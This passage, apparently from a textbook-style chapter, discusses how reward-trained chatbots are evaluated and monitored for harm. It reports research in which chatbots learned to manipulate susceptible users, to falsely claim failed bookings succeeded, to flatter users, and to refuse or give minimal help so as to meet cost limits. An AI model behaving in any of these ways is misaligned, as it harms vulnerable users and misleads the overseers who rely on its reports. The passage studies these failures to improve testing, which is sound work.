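When Lee and colleagues reduced the probability to a yes-or-no verdict, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. In a later breakdown, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, though there was no significant change there when measured with a different reference model. But the success rate of harmful requests on a standard benchmark fell from 29% to 16–17%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved both models.

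Two runs on one language model are weak evidence, but the direction of the results is consistent with the app example. A yes-or-no verdict gives a prompt a cost of zero on a day with a 30% chance of distress. A designer with a reasonably calibrated probability should probably use it as the cost instead of rounding it.

A system may exploit a faulty measure even without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that frontier models given new tasks scored well on the reward they could observe but fell short on hidden safety objectives.

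### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but a minority gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

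Even when susceptible users made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else appropriately. The starting descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions omitted these traits.

An average budget might not have prevented this even with perfect measurement, because it allows severe harm to a few users as long as the others are unharmed.

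Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as the original chatbot. Williams and colleagues then mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The chatbot's benchmark scores improved, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a booking task where the booking tool failed, chatbots trained without this filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, they stopped lying and instead discouraged users from making the trip, which is harder for a reviewer to recognise as manipulation.

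The researchers used language models to simulate users and built in the tendency to reward harmful replies. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, which is plausible given how people rate flattering advice.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is the company's early assessment, and it published no data that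 would let outsiders test it.

| Check before release | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Concentrated on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

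The user trial wasn't an independent check. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training, so a version trained to earn approval did well. The only warning came from the testers' impressions, which were outside the training signal. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and released the update.

OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The trial could not have corrected that, because a preference between two replies is weak evidence about weeks of use.

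### Meeting the limit by doing less

A system can also satisfy a cost limit by refusing to help or by saying as little as possible to distressed users. Suppose a distressed user writes to the invented app one evening. A warm, specific reply has a 10% chance of being labelled harmful, while a stock sentence advising the user to see a doctor has none. With the multiplier at 1.5, the warm reply loses 0.15 units of reward, so training reinforces it over the stock sentence only if it brings at least 0.15 more units of engagement. It may bring no extra engagement if it comforts the user enough that they go to bed.

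The problem is worse when the cost model rejects safe answers, as Pandit and colleagues found in Safe RLHF. Harmless replies then also use up the cost budget, and refusing becomes the response with the lowest measured cost for any sensitive prompt.

Lee and colleagues measured how far this can go in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows their results, with two training runs for each reward. A higher win rate means that another model more often chose the trained version's answers over the original's.

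| Reward used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Borderline prompts refused | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 18% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 5%, 5% | 48%, 77% | 17%, 20% |
| Jev's probability and helpfulness | 3%, 12% | 70%, 27% | 44%, 47% |

The training in the second row would look successful from the first column alone. Adding a reward for helpfulness restored most of the lost quality, but one of the two runs still refused 70% of borderline prompts. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who tests one trained model may learn little about the next, even with the same training setup.

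Counting refusals is the simplest way to detect this failure, but a system can be unhelpful without refusing. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large model that played no part in training to compare each answer with a reference answer and check for needless refusals, short template replies and answers that look safe without doing the task. A company running a support app could also compare replies to similar requests from distressed and calm users. If replies to distressed users are much shorter or more alike, the app may be giving them less help.

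The measured cost can fall because harmed users leave. If five of the ten heavily prompted users in the earlier group of 100 stop using the app, the average among those who remain falls from 1.5 to 0.79, although the app treats nobody better. The company therefore has to follow everyone who started, including those who left, and ask some of them why they left.

### Test suites with simulated conversations

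Several test suites now use language models to play users over many turns. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. ESC-Eval simulates distressed people to assess empathy, and ESC-Judge scores counselling conversations on how well they explore a problem, develop insight and move to action. According to the paper, such suites usually simulate cooperative users who want support.

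Their own suite uses less cooperative users, played by a language model, with personalities drawn from 298 ethically difficult dialogues. Instructions for each stage of the conversation move the user from hesitant confusion through blame and frustration to a direct challenge, and finally to weary indifference. GPT-4o then scores the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy and attention to the details of the user's situation.

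All five chatbots had weaknesses that appeared more often as the user's emotions intensified. Some repeated a refusal word for word. Others missed a change from hesitation to anger, or followed a sentence of sympathy with a generic moral rule. Deng and colleagues describe the results of a refusal-first policy as "safe yet unusable". GPT-4o, the best of the five, scored 8.4 for respectful tone but 7.2 for ethical guidance and 7.4 for empathy, so a test limited to politeness would have missed much of the problem.

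Three graduate-level researchers rated 70 dialogues to check GPT-4o's automated scores. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.70, which implies about 0.44 for a single rater. Its correlation with GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.34 for ethical guidance to 0.65 for empathy. This level of agreement is enough to detect large differences between chatbots but not to certify that one of them is safe.

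Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 as the judge left the overall ranking of the five chatbots unchanged, but finer comparisons were less stable. GPT-4o scored one of the chatbots, a version of Llama 3 trained for emotional support, higher on empathy than the ordinary version (6.9 against 6.4), while Gemini scored it slightly lower (6.2 against 6.3).

The raters were not clinicians, so these correlations don't directly measure agreement with clinical judgement. Clinicians' own errors also limit how high that agreement could be. If each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time, as OpenAI's figures suggested, even a perfect automated judge would match a single clinician only about 85% of the time. A suite should therefore report agreement among its clinicians as well as their agreement with the judge, since the second figure is hard to interpret without the first.

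### A second measure that training never used

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high score from a reward model is not enough, and it recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests, calibration checks and human judgements kept out of training. The same applies to a low measured cost. A company needs at least one other measure of harm that has not influenced training and does not share the cost measure's errors.

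Another automated judge may well share Jev's errors. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. It would have missed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Lee and colleagues also had people label 200 responses from the end of training. Ten of those that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and two much stronger models each caught one.

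Automated judges can also overstate harm. Only 13% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged had a human label of harmful. The two people who labelled them often disagreed (kappa of 0.21), so human labels are not a perfect standard either.

The invented app's company could ask users how they felt on 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged days. Users would report distress on about 91 of those days, with a margin of error of about 18. The trained app prompts on every unflagged day, so the company would estimate that the detector misses between 1.9 and 2.9 harmful prompts per user each month. A review of flagged days would find no errors, because this detector has no false alarms. Companies often review only what their systems flag, which is cheaper but can't reveal what the systems miss.

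### How many conversations are enough

If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no harmful case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 conversations include no harmful cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful cases is below about 0.1%. This limit rises to 0.16% with one harmful case and 0.21% with two.

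The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and representative. If 2% of users are especially vulnerable, a random sample of 3,000 conversations includes about 60 of theirs. Finding no harm in those 60 is compatible with a harm rate of nearly 5% in that group. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the company has to test 3,000 conversations from these users specifically, since a random sample would need about 150,000 conversations to include that many.

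Repeated conversations with the same simulated users add less information than conversations with new users. If 3,000 conversations come from 100 simulated users and the outcome depends entirely on the user, the effective sample size is 100. Finding no harm then gives a 95% upper limit of 3% on the harm rate. Missed cases also raise the limit. If the 3,000 conversations are independent but the reviewer catches only 60% of harmful ones, finding none gives a limit of 0.17% rather than 0.1%.

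A company that fixes problems and tests again also needs fresh conversations, because the old ones have influenced the system. Even with fresh conversations, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. If five versions each have a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

The same arithmetic shows why a developer has to test the finished system. Suppose each answer a model generates has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the worst case that Wachi and colleagues construct, the reward model scores any harmful answer above all the safe ones, so a system that generates 3,000 answers and returns the highest-scoring one returns a harmful answer 95% of the time. Testing single answers from the same model would show a harm rate of only about 0.1%.

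### Realistic conversations and realistic users

The test conversations should last as long as real ones. A ten-turn test can't reveal a failure that begins at turn 30. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns because training on longer ones, of up to ten turns, was unstable. Tests for dependence have to cover weeks of use with the app's memory switched on. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, and a test that starts with an empty history would miss this effect.

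Simulated users can behave unrealistically. In pilot tests for Deng and colleagues, some turned hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat, so the researchers added the staged instructions. Williams and colleagues used a different model for one setting because their usual one wasn't realistic enough. Other flaws may be harder to notice. Real people in distress may give one-word answers, change the subject or stop replying for two days, while language models tend to explain their feelings in full sentences.

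A company can check its simulated users by running them against versions of the app whose effects on real people it already knows. If the simulation rated the withdrawn GPT-4o update no worse than its predecessor, it would fail the check even if each conversation sounded convincing, because it has to predict which version leaves real users worse off. The company has to make this comparison separately for vulnerable groups, because a simulator based on typical users can be accurate on average and still mispredict the effects on the people most at risk.

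### Expert review, monitoring and a rule for stopping

Experts can notice problems that no test yet covers, as some of OpenAI's testers did. Their review is more useful if they read conversations without knowing which version produced them and record their objections before anyone sees the results of the user trial. They should judge the system's actions rather than its explanations. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

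Monitoring after release is necessary because even a very low rate of harm affects many people when a system is widely used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each person had one conversation a week and 0.1% of those conversations were harmful, a system that had passed the test of 3,000 would still produce 500,000 harmful conversations a week.

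Suppose experts review 1,000 random conversations from the invented app each week, and the company has decided it can accept harm in 0.1% of conversations, or about one of those reviewed each week. It could suspend the latest version whenever the experts find five or more harmful conversations in a week. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, there would still be about a 17% chance of suspending an acceptable version at least once in a year. If the rate rose to 0.5%, there would be a 56% chance of suspending the version within one week and an 81% chance within two. A lower threshold would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms, and the company has to choose the threshold before it has an interest in a particular result.

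Weekly counts work for harms that are visible in a single conversation. To measure loneliness or dependence, the company can release a new version to a random subset of users and compare them with the rest over several months. OpenAI's April rollout took two days, which left little time for such a comparison. The company noticed the obvious flattery by the end of that weekend, but it would not have noticed a slow increase in dependence that soon.

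After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases when proxy measurements or qualitative evidence indicate behaviour problems, even if user trials look good. This commitment would have changed the April decision only if someone had been required to act on the testers' doubts. A company can make such a commitment more definite by stating in advance who may stop a release, how many objections are enough to stop it, and what evidence is needed to resume it.

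The rule also has to specify what replaces the suspended version. Someone who relies on a support app may be harmed if it suddenly disappears or changes its manner. OpenAI was able to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. A company without a safe earlier version needs another arrangement, such as human staff who can contact the users most at risk, and has to pay for it before knowing whether it will be needed.
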